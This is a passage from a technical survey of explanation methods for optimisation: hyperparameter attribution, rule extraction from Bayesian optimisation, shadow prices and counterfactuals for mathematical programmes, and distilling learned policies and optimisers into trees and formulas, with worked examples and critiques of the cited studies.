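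The game also requires the best possible result for every group of inputs, which nobody knows for a real black box. Wever and colleagues substitute the best result that any of several optimisers found. In their test, these were the handicapped optimiser and a random search with 50,000 evaluations. If every optimiser misses the same narrow peak, the bias score will be zero, as it would be on the test function if they all stopped at 8. A negative score is therefore good evidence that the optimiser missed an improvement, but a score of zero is only weak evidence that it didn't.

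Finding all these best results takes a lot of computation because each group of hyperparameters needs its own search, and there are 128 groups for seven hyperparameters and 1,024 for ten. Wever and colleagues made this feasible by searching on surrogates of the tuning problems, but on one problem with ten hyperparameters the tunability game still took over eight hours, compared with two minutes for ablation. Shortening the searches is risky because, with up to 1,000 configurations per search, the explanations were unstable and contained complex interactions that disappeared with larger budgets. The explanations at 10,000 and 100,000 configurations looked similar.

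Wever and colleagues found a similar pattern when they explained the surrogate inside SMAC, a widely used Bayesian optimiser, after 1%, 5%, 25% and 100% of a budget of about 6,000 evaluations. The surrogate identified the most important hyperparameters early but needed many more evaluations to learn the interactions correctly. Explanations from early in a search are therefore more reliable about single inputs than about combinations.

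They also compared HyperSHAP with functional ANOVA by tuning only the two hyperparameters that each method ranked highest. On most of the datasets shown, HyperSHAP's tunability ranking led to better accuracy sooner. This supports using tunability to choose what to tune, although a test that measures gains from tuning naturally favours it.

### Rules for adjusting the result by hand

An engineer who receives a recommended setting often has to adjust it on the real machine, where the optimiser's objective may have left something out. Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2025), in *Explainable Bayesian Optimization*, developed TNTRules, short for "tune-no-tune rules", to show which parameters to adjust, within what bounds, and where alternative solutions might lie. The method works on the finished Gaussian process:

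1. Draw points uniformly from the search space, instead of using the optimiser's biased log, and record the predicted result and its uncertainty at each.
2. Group similar points step by step into a tree of clusters. Keep a branch together only if its predictions vary less than a chosen threshold.
3. Turn each cluster into a rule. The condition is the lowest and highest value of every parameter in the cluster, and the conclusion is the range of predicted results, extended by two standard deviations on each side.
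4. Rank the rules by a weighted score and discard the low-ranked ones. Half of the weight goes to how likely the region is to contain an optimum according to the Gaussian process.
5. Within a rule's region, find the parameters whose adjustment could still improve the result, and mark the others "no tune".

For the test function, a good rule would be that if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are between 1.27 and 1.87 and $x_3$ is between 2.84 and 3.14, the output is between 13.6 and 17.7. The maxima where $x_2$, $x_3$ or both have the opposite sign would need three more rules. Within the first rule's region, nearly all the variation comes from $x_3$, so the method would probably mark $x_3$ "tune" and the other two "no tune". "No tune" means only that the parameter is already near its best value. Moving $x_1$ or $x_2$ far from that value would still make the result much worse.

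Chakraborty and colleagues tested TNTRules on five functions with two inputs and on six combinations of neural network and dataset. They measured correctness as the share of sampled points in a rule's region whose predicted result fell within the rule's range. On the five functions, TNTRules produced one to four rules with 98 to 99% correctness, while the closest earlier method needed 5 to 25 rules for 94 to 99%. On the neural networks, it produced 3 to 23 rules with 81 to 100% correctness, against 21 to 69 rules and 61 to 99%. They state that TNTRules beat every alternative on every measure, but on one image-recognition task, ordinary decision rules reached 84% correctness with 977 rules, against 81% for TNTRules.

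These measures don't account for precision. The rule "any setting of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ gives an output between −10.74 and 17.74" is always correct for the test function and mentions every input, so it would score perfectly on all three of the paper's criteria: correctness, a small number of rules and coverage of all parameters. The width of the predicted ranges should therefore be reported alongside correctness. Better evidence for TNTRules is that its top-ranked rules enclosed the optimum that the search had found on four of the five functions. On the fifth, which has four minima, the rules it found received only moderate ranks.

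Most of these tests also measure correctness against the Gaussian process. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that if the Gaussian process describes the objective badly, the rules can match the model accurately but still be useless to the engineer. They expect wide predicted ranges to warn the engineer when this happens, but a Gaussian process can also predict narrow ranges that are wrong, as it would after the 27 trials that all score 0. They also note that the clustering works less well with many parameters, and they leave a study with real users to future work.

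### Which parts of an optimiser matter

A developer may want to know why one search algorithm does better than another across many problems. In *Explainable Benchmarking for Iterative Optimization Heuristics*, van Stein, Vermetten and colleagues (2024) treated an algorithm's components as the inputs and its performance as the output. They studied CMA-ES and differential evolution, two families of algorithm that improve a population of candidates over many generations. CMA-ES draws new candidates from a distribution and adapts the distribution's shape to the results. Differential evolution creates new candidates by adding the differences between existing candidates to another candidate.

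Both come as modular software in which each component has several interchangeable versions. The team tested all 52,128 combinations in a grid of options on 24 standard test functions, each with 5 and then 30 inputs. They ran each combination 25 times in each case, for a total of about 63 million searches. They scored each run by how good its best result was throughout the search, not only at the end. For each function, they then fitted a set of decision trees to predict the score from the components and applied TreeSHAP. They deliberately overfitted the trees, which is less of a problem than usual because the data already contain every combination in the grid.

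For CMA-ES, switching off the adaptation of the distribution's shape consistently hurt performance. Elitism, which keeps the best candidates from one generation to the next, helped on some functions and hurt on others. Small populations did better on most functions with a single optimum, while larger ones did better on some functions with many optima. The scores also showed that one method of generating random points behaved differently with 30 inputs. The team suspects that it becomes unstable there and biases the search.

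They included the random seed as if it were another component. The seed should have little influence, so a large score for it would suggest that luck accounts for much of the difference between runs. Its contribution was small for CMA-ES, even on hard functions, but relatively large for differential evolution on several. This check takes almost no extra work and would suit any study that attributes performance to settings.

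A component can have a small average effect but matter a great deal in the best algorithm. In differential evolution, the base vector is the candidate to which the differences are added. Across all configurations with five inputs, the choice of base vector seemed relatively unimportant. But in the configuration that performed best overall, changing it lowered the score of 0.57 by an average of 0.16, and only changing the population size lowered it more. The other components evidently worked well only with that base vector. The results depend on the budget of 10,000 evaluations per run, which was too small for components such as restarts to show their full value on the larger problems.

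### Optimisers written by language models

Language models can now write whole optimisation algorithms, which makes the list of possible components open-ended. In *From Performance to Understanding*, van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025) object that the systems generating these algorithms rarely show why a design works or which components are responsible. They propose a cycle in which a language model generates algorithms, explainable benchmarking attributes the algorithms' performance to their components, and researchers relate the results to measurable features of the problems. The resulting design rules would then guide the next round of generation.

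van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2026), in *LLaMEA-SAGE*, put a simple version of this into practice. Their system describes each generated program by features of its code, such as its length, the depth of its structure, its number of parameters and its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code. It fits decision trees that predict performance from these features and finds the feature with the largest SHAP value for the program about to be modified. It then adds a sentence to the language model's instructions, asking it to increase or decrease that feature.

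In a small experiment on five functions, with 200 generated programs per run, the guided system improved faster than the unguided one at first, but the two ended with similar performance. The difference over the whole run was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). With only five pairs of runs, the test could not have given a p-value below 0.0625 even if the guided system had done better in every pair. In a larger experiment on more varied functions, the guided system outperformed the unguided one and two other leading methods.

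A faster search doesn't show that the explanation was right. The sign of the SHAP value determines the direction of the requested change, but as the previous section explained, it doesn't show which change would help. In the small experiment, the system began giving instructions after only eight programs, and nearly all the instructions were to increase something, usually a form of complexity. The paper warns against reading this as a general preference for complex algorithms and doesn't claim that the correlations are causal. It didn't include a comparison with randomly chosen instructions, which would have shown whether the SHAP values helped or whether any specific request would have worked as well.

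## Explaining the answer of a mathematical programme

Because a mathematical programme has a written objective and constraints, an analyst can often calculate exactly what the methods for black boxes only estimate. The answer can still be opaque to the people it affects, among whom *Explainable Optimization* (Aydın, Birbil and colleagues, 2026) names patients, workers and citizens. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) gives the example of Boston's public schools, which used optimisation to plan bus routes and start times. The plan would have saved 12 million dollars a year, but it changed the start times of 85% of schools, by a median of one hour, and the district dropped it after strong opposition from some school communities. An explanation could have shown parents what keeping the old times would cost, though it wouldn't have made the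 new ones more convenient. *It Was a Magical Box* (Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell, 2025) reports from interviews with developers that trust in a result depended on continuing discussion with the people who would use it.

### Binding constraints and shadow prices

Suppose a workshop makes $x$ units of one product and $y$ of another. It can make at most four units in total and at most three of the first product. The second product earns 2 per unit and the first earns $c$, which varies between 1 and 3:

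$$\max_{x,y}\; cx + 2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \le 4,\quad x \le 3,\quad x, y \ge 0.$$

If $c = 3$, the best plan is (3, 1), with a profit of 11. Both limits are binding, meaning that the plan uses them up. The shadow price of a limit is the change in the best possible profit per unit increase in the limit. Raising the total limit to 5 would make the best plan (3, 2) and the profit 13, so that limit has a shadow price of 2. Raising the limit on the first product to 4 instead would make the best plan (4, 0) and the profit 12, so its shadow price is 1. In a linear programme, a limit that isn't binding has a shadow price of zero.

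| Limit | Current value | Shadow price | Values over which the price holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total production | 4 | 2 | 3 and above |
| First product | 3 | 1 | 0 to 4 |

The profits per unit have similar ranges. The plan (3, 1) stays optimal as long as $c$ is at least 2 or, with $c$ at 3, as long as the second product earns between 0 and 3 per unit. These calculations make up post-optimality analysis, and solvers for linear programmes can usually report them along with the plan.

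Multiplying each limit by its shadow price and adding the results gives 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 11, the whole profit. As with attribution scores, a limit's share can differ from the effect of removing it. The limit on the first product accounts for 3 of the 11, but removing it would add only 1, because its shadow price falls to zero once the limit reaches 4.

Each range also holds only if nothing else changes. Suppose the total limit falls to 3.2 and the limit on the first product rises to 3.8. Both values are inside their ranges, and the shadow prices predict a profit of 11 − 1.6 + 0.8 = 10.2. But the best plan is (3.2, 0), which earns 9.6.

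Re-solving the problem with a different supply is a simple way to check a shadow price. Fellahi does this for a factory that makes chairs and tables, where material has a shadow price of 6.67 for supplies between 50 and 200 units. Cutting the supply from 80 units to 60 lowers the profit by 133.33, which matches the shadow price multiplied by the 20 units removed.

### Ties and whole numbers

A linear programme can have more than one correct set of shadow prices. If the workshop's limit on the first product were 4 instead of 3, the best plan at $c = 3$ would be (4, 0). Raising that limit would not change the optimal value, while lowering it by one unit would reduce the value by 1. Any shadow price from 0 to 1 is consistent with the solution, and a solver reports only one of them. Fellahi ran three solvers on a standard test problem with 27 constraints and 32 variables. All three found the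 same optimal value, but two gave one constraint a shadow price of −2.27 and the third gave it 0. An analyst who finds that a constraint has more than one valid shadow price should re-solve with the limit slightly higher and slightly lower, and report both effects.

Programmes whose variables must be whole numbers have no shadow prices. When asked for one, most of the solvers that Fellahi tested return an error or nothing, but one returns 0, which a user could easily take to mean that the limit doesn't matter. A common substitute is to drop the whole-number requirement and use the shadow prices of the resulting linear programme, but these can be badly wrong for the original problem.

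In Fellahi's example, five tasks go to three production lines at a minimum cost of 43. The plan uses only half of line A's capacity, so the limit on line A isn't binding. Yet one more unit of capacity there would cut the cost to 41, because two tasks that didn't fit together would then fit. The shadow price from the linear version gives a saving of only 0.5. Fellahi's software library, pyoptexplain, therefore reports no shadow prices for whole-number problems and lets the user change a limit and solve again.

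### The smallest change that gives another plan

Shadow prices show what more capacity is worth, but someone who loses out under a plan usually wants to know what would have to be different. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the data that would make a plan of the requested kind optimal. Let $\theta$ be the current data, $D$ the set of plans that the person asking would accept, and $X^*(\theta')$ the set of optimal plans for changed data $\theta'$. Kurtz and colleagues look for the smallest change $\|\theta' - \theta\|$ that meets one of three conditions:

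- Weak: at least one optimal plan is acceptable, so $X^*(\theta') \cap D$ is not empty.
- Strong: every optimal plan is acceptable, so $X^*(\theta') \subseteq D$.
- Relative: some acceptable plan satisfies the constraints and costs at most a chosen multiple of the original optimum.

Suppose $c$ is 1.5, so that the workshop makes four units of the second product and none of the first. The maker of the first product asks what profit per unit would lead the workshop to make at least one. The weak answer is $c = 2$, where the plans (0, 4) and (3, 1) both earn 8, as does every mixture of them, so the solver might still return (0, 4). Any $c$ above 2 meets the strong condition, but there is no smallest such value. If the workshop accepts a profit 5% below its current 8, the relative answer is $c = 1.6$, where the plan (1, 3) earns 7.6. The workshop would have to choose that plan deliberately, since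 (0, 4) still earns more.

These differences matter to anyone who acts on the answer. Kurtz and colleagues describe a food-aid programme that buys the cheapest basket meeting a set of nutritional requirements. The optimal basket is 1,750 grams of wheat from one supplier. A second supplier asks how far her prices must fall before the programme buys at least 100 grams of beans and 250 grams of rice from her. The relative answer is to cut her wheat price from 500 to 29.1, which leaves room in the budget for her beans and rice. At that price, however, the cheapest basket contains only her wheat, again 1,750 grams. The weak answer is to cut her price for beans from 1,434 to 150 and for rice from 1,336 to 75. Her basket then costs as much as the original one, but the solver still returned the original.

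A two-hour search found no strong answer, and none exists. In this example, any basket with enough fat also has enough energy and protein, so buying only the food with the cheapest fat is always optimal, although a mixture can cost the same.

Under conditions that Kurtz and colleagues set out, relative counterfactuals take about as long to compute as the original linear programme takes to solve. Weak and strong counterfactuals are much harder to compute. On the full version of the diet problem, weak counterfactuals for prices took up to a minute, and strong ones were too numerically unstable to report.

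Whole-number problems are harder still. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether a counterfactual exists is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, even if only one constraint can change. Problems in this class are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones, and checking a proposed change means solving a whole-number programme. The paper's exact methods took up to a few hours on knapsack problems (choosing items within a weight limit) with up to 40 items.

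*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) presents a faster approximate method. It samples changes to the data and tests each one by solving the problem with and without the requested feature. If the two optimal values are equal, the change is a weak counterfactual. A decision tree then separates the changes that work from those that don't, and the method searches the promising regions for the smallest change. On 125 knapsack problems where both methods found an answer, the median time was 21 seconds, against 989 for the exact method, and the median size of the change was 37, against 36. The comparison slightly favours the new method because it could use fractional changes. On 13 other problems, only the exact method found an answer.

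### Fitting surrogates to re-solved problems

A counterfactual covers only one alternative. An analyst can describe more generally how the plan responds to its data by changing the data slightly many times, solving each version, and fitting a simple model to the results, much as LIME does for a classifier. Analysts usually fit one linear model for the optimal value and another for each decision, but these models can contradict one another.

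In the workshop example, the plan jumps from (0, 4) to (3, 1) when $c$ passes 2. Let $u = c - 2$, and suppose the samples cover the range of $c$ evenly. The best separate linear fits are

$$x = 1.5 + 2.25u, \qquad y = 2.5 - 2.25u, \qquad \text{profit} = 8.75 + 1.5u.$$

| $c$ | True plan | Fitted plan | True profit | Fitted profit | Profit of the fitted plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 4) | (−0.75, 4.75) | 8 | 7.25 | 8.75 |
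| 2 | (0, 4) or (3, 1) | (1.5, 2.5) | 8 | 8.75 | 8 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (3.75, 0.25) | 11 | 10.25 | 11.75 |

At $c = 3$ the predicted plan breaks the limit on the first product. It would earn 11.75, while the separate profit model predicts 10.25 and the true figure is 11. Each line is already the best linear fit to its own output, so more samples wouldn't remove the contradiction. Profit includes the term $cx$, so if the predicted $x$ changes with $c$, the profit of the predicted plan contains a squared term, here $8 + 1.5u + 2.25u^2$, which no straight line can match.

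The fitted plans do respect the total limit, because every sampled plan has $x + y = 4$ and least squares preserves any linear relation whose coefficients stay fixed. In *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025) prove the corresponding result for the objective, that separate least-squares fits agree about the value if the objective is linear and only the constraints vary. The fits can still break a constraint. In one of the paper's examples, the predicted plan uses 11.7 units of a resource when only 10 are available.

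### How CLEMO penalises contradictions

Otto and colleagues propose CLEMO, which fits all the models together. It samples data $\theta^i$ near the current data, solves each version, and assigns weights $w^i$ as LIME does. It then minimises

$$\sum_i w^i\Big[\,\|g(\theta^i) - h(\theta^i)\|^2 + \lambda_1\big(g_f(\theta^i) - f(g_x(\theta^i);\theta^i)\big)^2 + \lambda_2\,\delta\big(g_x(\theta^i)\big)\Big].$$

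Here $h$ contains the solver's results and $g$ contains the fitted ones, where $g_f$ is the fitted value and $g_x$ is the fitted plan. The function $f$ is the objective as written, and $\delta$ is the total amount by which the fitted plan breaks the constraints. The first term measures the error of the fit, the second measures the gap between the predicted value and the value of the predicted plan, and the third measures broken constraints. For the separate fits at $c = 3$, the second term is (10.25 − 11.75)², or 2.25, and the third is 0.75, before multiplying by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. For yes-or-no decisions, CLEMO replaces the linear model with a logistic one, which predicts a probability.

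Complete coherence can greatly reduce accuracy. In the workshop example, the profit of the predicted plan is a straight line only if the predicted $x$ doesn't depend on $c$. The best linear fits that never contradict one another or break a limit are $x = 1.5$, $y = 2.5$ and a profit of $8 + 1.5u$. Their total squared error is 5.25, four times the 1.31 of the separate fits. They also no longer show that a higher $c$ leads the workshop to make more of the first product, which was the most useful fact in the explanation. CLEMO's penalties produce a compromise between the separate fits and the fully coherent ones, and the analyst controls the balance by choosing $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

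Otto and colleagues tested CLEMO on three kinds of problem, comparing it with separate linear or logistic fits:

| Problem | Error of the fit | Disagreement about the value | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | almost unchanged | −94% | −61% |
| Knapsack | +10 to 12% | −58 to −67% | more than −99% |
| Vehicle routing | almost unchanged | −5% | −3% |

The shortest-path test varied one number that affected the lengths of the routes. The knapsack test used 40 problems, each with 25 items that could be taken in part, and varied every item's value and weight. The paper's text reports a loss of accuracy of roughly 20% on the knapsack test, but its figures show 10 to 12%. Separate decision trees fitted the knapsack results more accurately than either method but produced far more contradictions. In the routing test, a heuristic spent five seconds planning routes for four vehicles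 and 16 customers. This test varied the customers' demands and the costs of travel between them and the depot.

In two of the tests, CLEMO's error in predicting the decisions was slightly lower than that of the separate fits. Separate fits should have the lowest possible error for models of that form, so the software probably hadn't fitted them perfectly, and enforcing coherence may increase the error a little more than it appears to.

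The paper calls the routing explanation significantly more coherent, which is hard to reconcile with improvements of 3 and 5%. Sampling was also most needed in that test. A knapsack problem with divisible items is a linear programme, so exact shadow prices and ranges were available. Because only one number changed, an analyst could also have found every point at which the shortest path switches.

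Coherence doesn't make an explanation stable either. When Otto and colleagues repeated the knapsack analysis with new samples, the lists of the most influential inputs overlapped by 45 to 68% on average, about the same as for separate linear fits.

### Choosing between exact analysis and sampling

For a linear programme solved to optimality, exact analysis is usually preferable. It describes the workshop's behaviour completely. If $c$ is below 2, the best plan is to make four units of the second product, which earns 8; if $c$ is above 2, it is to make three of the first and one of the second, which earns $3c + 2$. Parametric programming finds such regions exactly, but when many numbers change, there may be too many regions to read. *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024) notes that explanations based on sensitivity analysis often require mathematical training, so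 it helps to put the results in plain terms such as "one more hour of labour is worth 16.67, up to 60 more hours".

Re-solving can also answer specific questions about whole-number problems, if each run is fast enough. On a linear programme with 200 constraints and 160 variables, Fellahi re-solved each changed version in about two milliseconds. Kurtz and colleagues recommend using such what-if runs alongside counterfactuals, because the runs are much easier to compute. A school could ask what the best plan would cost if its start time stayed the same, and answering would take one extra constraint and one more run.

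When the solver is a heuristic, sampling is the only general way to find out how its answers respond to the data. Shadow prices describe the optimal plan, which may not be the plan the heuristic returned. The thousand samples in the routing test took about 83 minutes to solve, and some would be worth running twice, since a heuristic with a time limit can return different plans for the same data. CLEMO works with any solver, but its penalties require a written objective and constraints, so it can't be applied to a true black box such as the battery experiments.

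It also helps to look at the sampled plans before fitting anything to them. In the workshop example, a list of the samples would show only two different plans, with a switch between them at $c = 2$. That description is simpler and more accurate than any of the linear fits.

Contradictions matter less when a fitted rule determines the plan instead of describing it afterwards. Goerigk, Hartisch and Merten (2026), in *Sparse Linear Surrogates for Interpretable Budget Allocation*, fit short linear rules that set each spending category's share of a budget. They rescale the shares to add to 1, and a solver then picks the best projects within each share. The people affected can read the rule that set the shares, but the plan may be worse than the one an unrestricted solver would find.

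## Distilling a learned policy or optimiser into a readable model

Goerigk and colleagues made their budget rules readable by choosing a readable form before fitting anything. When a neural network has already learned a rule by trial and error, someone has to translate it into a readable form. Such a rule, called a policy, takes a state (the situation as the system observes it) and returns an action. Distillation trains a student, such as a small decision tree, to choose the same actions as the network, its teacher. The student may be meant to explain the teacher or to replace it, and it can do one well and the other badly.

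### The procedure

1. Run the teacher and record the states it meets and the actions it chooses, or its probabilities for all the actions.
2. Choose the student's form, such as a decision tree, a list of rules or a formula, and the inputs it may use.
3. Train the student to predict the recorded actions.
4. Prune the student by removing parts that contribute little.
5. Measure fidelity, which is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, on a set of states $D$ that played no part in the training. For a policy, fidelity is usually the share of states in which the student $\pi_S$ and the teacher $\pi_T$ choose the same action:
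$$F = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D}\mathbf{1}\{\pi_S(s) = \pi_T(s)\}.$$
6. Run the student in the teacher's place and compare the results.

The last step is necessary because fidelity weights every state equally. Suppose any action is safe in 95% of states, but only one action avoids a crash in the other 5%. A student that matches the teacher only in that 5% never crashes, despite its fidelity of 5%, while one that matches the teacher everywhere else has a fidelity of 95% and crashes the first time it reaches one of those states.

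The idea dates from the 1990s, when Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's TREPAN grew a decision tree from a trained network. Whenever too few examples reached a branch, TREPAN generated new inputs and recorded the network's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) popularised the word "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted smaller and faster networks rather than readable ones, and they trained the student on the teacher's probabilities because these contain more information than its top predictions. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) developed VIPER, which distils policies into decision trees so that people can prove properties of the trees. They proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong.

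VIPER also deals with a problem that arises because a policy's actions, unlike an image classifier's labels, determine which states it meets next. If a teacher always keeps a car in the middle of the lane, a student trained on its driving has no examples from the edge of the road. A small error takes the student towards the edge, where it makes larger errors. If the student errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the teacher's states, and each error can spoil all the remaining steps, the expected damage over $H$ steps grows with $\varepsilon H^2$ rather than $\varepsilon H$.

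The remedy is to run the student, record the action the teacher would have taken in each state the student reaches, add these examples to the data and train again. VIPER also weights each state by $\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the teacher's estimate of the future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. States in which a wrong action could greatly reduce the reward therefore count for more in training.

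### Pruning

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled neural policies for standard control tasks into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The trees earned about the same reward as the neural policies on several tasks, much less on two simulated robots (5,023 against 8,898 and 1,815 against 3,917), and more on one version of a moon-landing task (233 against 149).

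They then removed the branches that the policy visited least, reran the smaller tree and kept each cut only if the reward stayed above a limit. Rerunning the tree matters because a rarely visited branch can be crucial. On another version of the moon-landing task, the average reward fell from 236 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, then rose to 206 with 32. Rewards varied between runs by about 90 to 160 either way, so some of this recovery may be luck, and choosing the best of many noisy results tends to overstate how good it is.

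A tree with 32 leaves is far easier to read than one with 1,024. But Ringer and Tokic accepted each cut based on its reward, without checking whether the tree still agreed with the teacher network. The pruned tree may therefore control well but no longer describe that network.

### A power grid whose students outperformed their teacher

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, tested distillation on a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. A controller can redirect power away from an overloaded line by changing which equipment in a substation connects to which busbar, a shared conductor. The teacher was a neural network trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to choose among 219 actions.

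Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. For each state, they sampled three actions from the teacher's probabilities. They trained two students on these data, a decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total. They ran every controller on 100 new episodes, each lasting up to three weeks of simulated time.

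| Controller | Chose the teacher's top action | Chose one of the teacher's top three | Episodes completed | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | – | – | 3 | 1,821 |
| Teacher | – | – | 37 | 4,530 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 99.9% | 59 | 5,584 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 93.8% | 59 | 5,581 |

Both students did better than the teacher. The forest did as well as the tree, although it agreed with the teacher much less. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest three reasons why the students did better. The teacher's training had not fully converged, so it still picked poor actions at random in some states, whereas the students always choose the same action in the same state. The training data concentrated on stressed states, and trees handle yes-or-no facts about connections easily. Running the teacher with its top action every time would test the first reason, but they don't report doing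 this.

The two students' runs totalled 472,802 and 472,804 steps. Yet the students must choose different actions in at least 15% of the test states, because their agreement with the teacher differs by that much. Either they rarely meet such states when they are in control, or the choice of action rarely matters there.

Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of each input to measure how much each controller depended on it. The teacher depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, most of all line 11. Both students depended mainly on topology, meaning which equipment was connected to which busbar. An operator who read the student tree as an account of the teacher network would therefore wrongly conclude that the network also depends mainly on topology.

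The training data may have contributed to this difference. Every recorded state had a heavily loaded line, so the students had less variation in loading to learn from, much as the effect of $x_1$ can't be seen in an optimiser's log once $x_1$ has settled at π/2. Loading also depends on topology, and Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that shuffling can mislead when inputs are correlated. If the tree itself ran the grid, it would still describe the controller exactly, but it wouldn't necessarily be safe, since in one episode it briefly drove a line above 120% of its limit.

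The fidelity of 78.3% is also hard to judge because Dmitruka and Freivalds don't report how often a rule that always chose the most common action would agree with the teacher. In the recorded data, the teacher chose action 147 about 2,700 times and action 67 about 1,540 times, so always choosing 147 would match at most 64% of the recorded choices. It could match the teacher's top action more often. In a drawing of the tree's first three levels, one branch covers 89.6% of the samples and predicts action 147. If the tree chose 147 throughout that branch, at most 10.4 points of its 78.3% agreement could come from the other samples. Always choosing 147 would then agree with the teacher in at least about 68% of states, which is more than the forest does.

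The full tree has 18 levels, so that branch probably divides further, and the true figure is unknown. A useful extra baseline would be a controller that makes the same one or two switches whenever a line is overloaded. If it also completed 59 episodes, the rest of the tree's rules would add little.

### Fidelity and performance in two Atari games

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, report even larger differences between fidelity and performance. They trained networks to play Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, with the screen compressed into 16 numbers. They used Shapley values to calculate how much each number contributed to the network's choice in states from 1,000 episodes. They sorted these states into as many clusters as there are actions and picked one state on the boundary between each pair of clusters. They then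 fitted simple student models to the network's actions in the boundary states.

In Ms. Pac-Man, one student matched its teacher in 82.9% of states but played badly. In Road Runner, another matched its teacher in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the teacher. The low figure in Road Runner is not surprising, because each student learned from only one state per pair of clusters, which gave 36 states in Ms. Pac-Man (9 actions) and 153 in Road Runner (18 actions). All of these states were on boundaries, where the teacher's choice is least typical.

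Some of the student models also have an unsuitable form. One was a linear regression that predicts the action's number and rounds it down, so a prediction of 6.37 means action 6. But the actions are numbered arbitrarily, so action 6 is not meaningfully halfway between actions 5 and 7.

The decision trees are small, but they test features that Qian and Zhao acknowledge lack semantic meaning. The first test in one tree, for example, is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Qian and Zhao asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out the tree's action in four trials and to rate their trust in it. The trials measure whether people can follow the tree, which someone can do by comparing numbers correctly without learning anything about the game or the network.

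### How large a readable tree can be

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, built much larger trees whose tests do have meanings. The trees imitate policy networks that control five drones, which move on a 20 by 20 grid, exchange coded messages and try to reach three targets. The trees matched the networks in 78.2% of decisions when they used the drones' raw observations, and in 97.9% when they could use 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target.

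Each of these trees has about 1,800 internal nodes, which contain the tests, compared with 99 in the power-grid tree. Reducing the maximum depth from 15 tests to 10 lowered fidelity to 91.2%, while increasing it to 20 raised fidelity only to 98.3% and more than doubled the number of nodes.

Such a tree is readable in that anyone can trace a single decision through at most 15 tests. But finding out whether the drones ever collide would mean going through all 1,801 leaves and working out how each decision leads to the next. Farooq and Iqbal gave this task to a model checker, a program that computes the probability of events by working through a system's possible states. It calculated a 0.3% probability of a collision in an episode, below their limit of 1%, and found that the trees met 16 of 18 requirements. For human auditors, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that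 lead to collision-prone leaves. These are short enough to read, but they don't show dangers that start elsewhere in the tree.

Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves, but accept that a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one. The Atari trees support this. Readability is best defined by a task, such as predicting the next action, finding a dangerous rule or noticing that the policy ignores an important input, because a tree can be suitable for one of these tasks and useless for another.

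The model checker's results apply to the trees, and the networks disagree with the trees in 2.1% of decisions. Farooq and Iqbal prove a bound on how much this can matter. If $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities of a bad event under the network and the tree, $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ the rate of disagreement, then

$$p_T \le p_S + H\varepsilon = 0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2 .$$

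The researchers acknowledge that the bound is useless here, since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. They therefore ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the trees' 0.3%. The chance of reaching all three targets differed more, at 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the trees. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was close enough for a collision, which helps explain the similar collision rates. The simulations are stronger evidence about the networks than the model checker's result.

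### Formulas for learned optimisers

A formula may suit a learned rule better than a tree would if the rule returns a number instead of choosing among actions. One example is a learned optimiser, a neural network that trains other neural networks. At each step it receives the gradient (the slope of the error with respect to each parameter) and returns a change to each parameter. Traditional optimisers compute this change with a hand-written formula. The simplest is gradient descent, $\Delta x = -\alpha g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

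Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, distilled learned optimisers into formulas by symbolic regression. This method starts with a population of formulas, changes them at random and keeps those that fit the data well without being too complicated. The data were the gradients that the learned optimiser received while training small image-recognition networks, and the steps it took in response. One of the resulting formulas is

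$$\Delta x_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\text{asinh}(t)}\left[\text{erfc}\Big(\sinh(g_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{19} c_i \tanh(g_{t-i})\Big) - 1\right].$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, rescaled so that gradients have a variance of 1. The formula has four parts:

- The factor in front of the bracket sets the largest possible step. It falls from 0.013 at the start to about 0.0011 at step 10 and 0.00016 at step 100. Many hand-designed optimisers also reduce their steps over time.
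- The function $\text{erfc}(z) - 1$ goes from 1 when $z$ is very negative to −1 when $z$ is very positive. The bracket therefore makes the parameter move against a large gradient, but never by more than the largest step. Engineers call this kind of limit gradient clipping.
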